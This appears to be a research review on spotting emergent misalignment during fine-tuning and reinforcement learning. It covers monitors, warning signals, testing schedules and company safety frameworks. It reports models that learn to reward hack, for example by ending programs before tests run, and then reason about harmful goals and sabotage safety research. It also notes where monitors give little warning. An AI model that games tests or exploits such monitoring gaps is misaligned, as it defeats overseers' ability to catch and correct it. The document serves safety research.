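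A peak in the gradient norm may not be a dependable warning of misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. The model became misaligned, but the only clear peak they found was near step 200, and they considered it spurious. The direction of the trained weights also turned suddenly at about the same step, but this did not match the misalignment scores either.

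The researchers also found that training data can easily mislead. About 40 examples of good advice at first seemed to fix the model's misalignment permanently. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, each with over 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment stayed level until step 8, by which time the model had learned 93% of the task, and then fell sharply. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the last checkpoint without a significant difference from the secure-code copy came between steps 8 and 36. For one model, it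 came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

These steps mark when misalignment became detectable, which may be later than when it began. They still suggest that stopping early could avoid most of the misalignment, since the models had learned an average of 93% of the task by then. However, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one kind of data, and found none that improved alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Both results could be right, because a model's task performance may be near its peak while its training loss is still falling.

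Another possible warning sign is an increase in made-up statements. The 2026 workshop paper *Emergent Misalignment* tracked a 7-billion-parameter model during fine-tuning. When the model was trained on medical data, made-up statements spiked about 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious behaviour appeared. They also increased with maths data, but no malicious behaviour followed, so the warning would have been a false alarm. The paper describes the overall change as gradual.

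Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested a monitor on new datasets. Every ten steps, they gave the model 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its hidden states had moved along seven directions, including honesty and power-seeking. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers to a separate set of questions were misaligned. The monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones.

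The first alarm came at or before the first dangerous checkpoint in 20 of 24 dangerous runs, but the average lead was only 0.4 steps. The monitor takes little compute and is useful for deciding when to run a full behavioural test, but it gives almost no advance notice. It may also need recalibrating for a new training method. In runs that trained all the weights instead of a small added set, the size of the movement levelled off by step 10 and no longer tracked how far misalignment had progressed.

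### Misalignment when a model learns to cheat

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack on programming tasks also began to reason about harmful goals and to sabotage safety research.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main effect in a 70-billion-parameter model. They trained it for only 24 steps on 103 programming problems with incorrect test cases and hints about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat and levelled off once it cheated almost every time. GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group receives the same reward, which explains why misalignment stopped rising. Misalignment did not rise this way in runs where the model never learned to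 cheat.

The timing alone would be weak evidence that cheating caused the wider change. A better test was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but ended up about as well aligned as models that hadn't learned to cheat. So what a model learns from cheating seems to depend on how the training presents it. But Jose and Stastny cite another replication, on different models, in which telling the model this had no measurable benefit.

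### Testing abilities and testing dispositions

An ability is what a model can do, while a disposition is what it tends to do. The models in the cheating experiment had the same ability to cheat with or without the instruction but different dispositions, so a test of how well they could cheat would not have told them apart.

Dispositions can change quickly. The fine-tuning runs that caused misalignment lasted from about 40 steps to several hundred, which adds almost nothing to the total compute used to train a large model. A developer who tested only at every fourfold increase in compute might therefore miss the change. Dispositions should instead be tested after every stage of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and during the longer stages.

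Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. Schreiber and Goldstein used 720 answers to test each model. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, a test of that size has about an even chance of finding none. Barez and colleagues cite a statistical method that uses a small sample of queries to estimate the risk of harmful behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries.

Asking a model about its attitudes before reinforcement learning can also give a misleading picture of how it will turn out afterwards. Jose and Stastny trained one version of a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged, so it seemed that learning to cheat would not make it misaligned. After reinforcement learning, however, its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, compared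 with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not seen the documents.

The main difficulty in testing for an ability is getting the model to perform at its best, and fine-tuning a copy can help with this. Because some abilities fade and return, a failed attempt at one checkpoint doesn't rule out the ability at the next.

### What companies require during training

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on whether they state how often they test, either by growth in effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) or by fixed time periods. One company scores 0%. Its framework says only that it typically repeats evaluations as a model "nears or completes training".

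Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases its deadlines on the calendar and how models are used rather than on the amount of training. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has publicly analysed.

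According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026, the policy has instead contained recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't commit to following alone. Anthropic still promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and is clearly ahead of its competitors.

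OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. This rule works only if OpenAI notices in time that a model has reached that level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that risk assessment "may take place" during development. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* does call for evaluations that can run more often, and notes that models sometimes improve without a major new training run.

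More frequent tests don't help if they measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks whose failures OpenAI discovered only during limited internal use, because the existing tests had not captured them. OpenAI paused access and built new tests.

OpenAI made larger changes after the Hugging Face incident. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, kept its largest planned run on hold, and began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

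The company also expanded its monitoring of reinforcement learning that involves tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as running the models themselves.

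Continuous monitoring weakens the premise that developers check models only at intervals, though mainly when the concern is a model's dispositions. It can catch a harmful action, but an ability that the model has no occasion to use may stay hidden until someone tests for it.

Judging the results also takes time. OpenAI determined on August 7, 2026 that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that it had. If training continues while staff gather evidence, a short warning period can end before they decide. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later in September, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this.

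By November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools.

### Internal monitoring or more behavioural tests

Developmental interpretability studies how structures form inside a model during training. It could be useful for safety because a structure may be measurable before it affects behaviour, and measuring it can take far fewer resources than running a full set of tests. The field could also help developers change what a model learns. Barez and colleagues describe persona vectors, which are directions in a model's hidden states that correspond to character traits. Movement along these directions during fine-tuning correlates strongly with changes in personality, and adjusting the hidden states during training can limit a trait.

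The main weakness of using training stages to anticipate dangerous capabilities is that researchers usually have to understand a mechanism before they can watch for it. Methods that find stages from the local learning coefficient (LLC) don't need a known mechanism, but so far researchers have mostly used them after training to match stages to events they already knew about.

Behavioural tests measure the dangerous ability or tendency directly, even if nobody knows how the model produces it. A developer can add a safety margin by acting at a score below the dangerous level, which works if the score rises gradually. But if the whole transition falls between two tests, the earlier score is still at its starting level, and no margin on that score would help. The developer then needs a test that responds sooner, such as one that scores each step of a task separately or uses a fine-tuned copy of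 the checkpoint.

For anticipating an unfamiliar ability, there is currently better evidence for frequently testing fine-tuned copies of a model than for relying on internal alarms. Snell and colleagues' tests gave enough warning for a practical testing schedule, whereas Howe's alarm gave little warning and required a known precursor. Internal monitors are more useful between tests, when they can prompt an extra test as soon as something changes.

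A complete system would also have to act on the results. Barez and colleagues describe a loop in which developers set an acceptable range for a quantity, then track it across checkpoints. If it leaves that range, they change the training or return to an earlier checkpoint, then check that the problem doesn't come back. Barez and colleagues found no published system that does all of this at scale. OpenAI's monitoring comes close in some respects, because an alert can stop a run, but it responds to individual actions rather than to changes in an ability between checkpoints.
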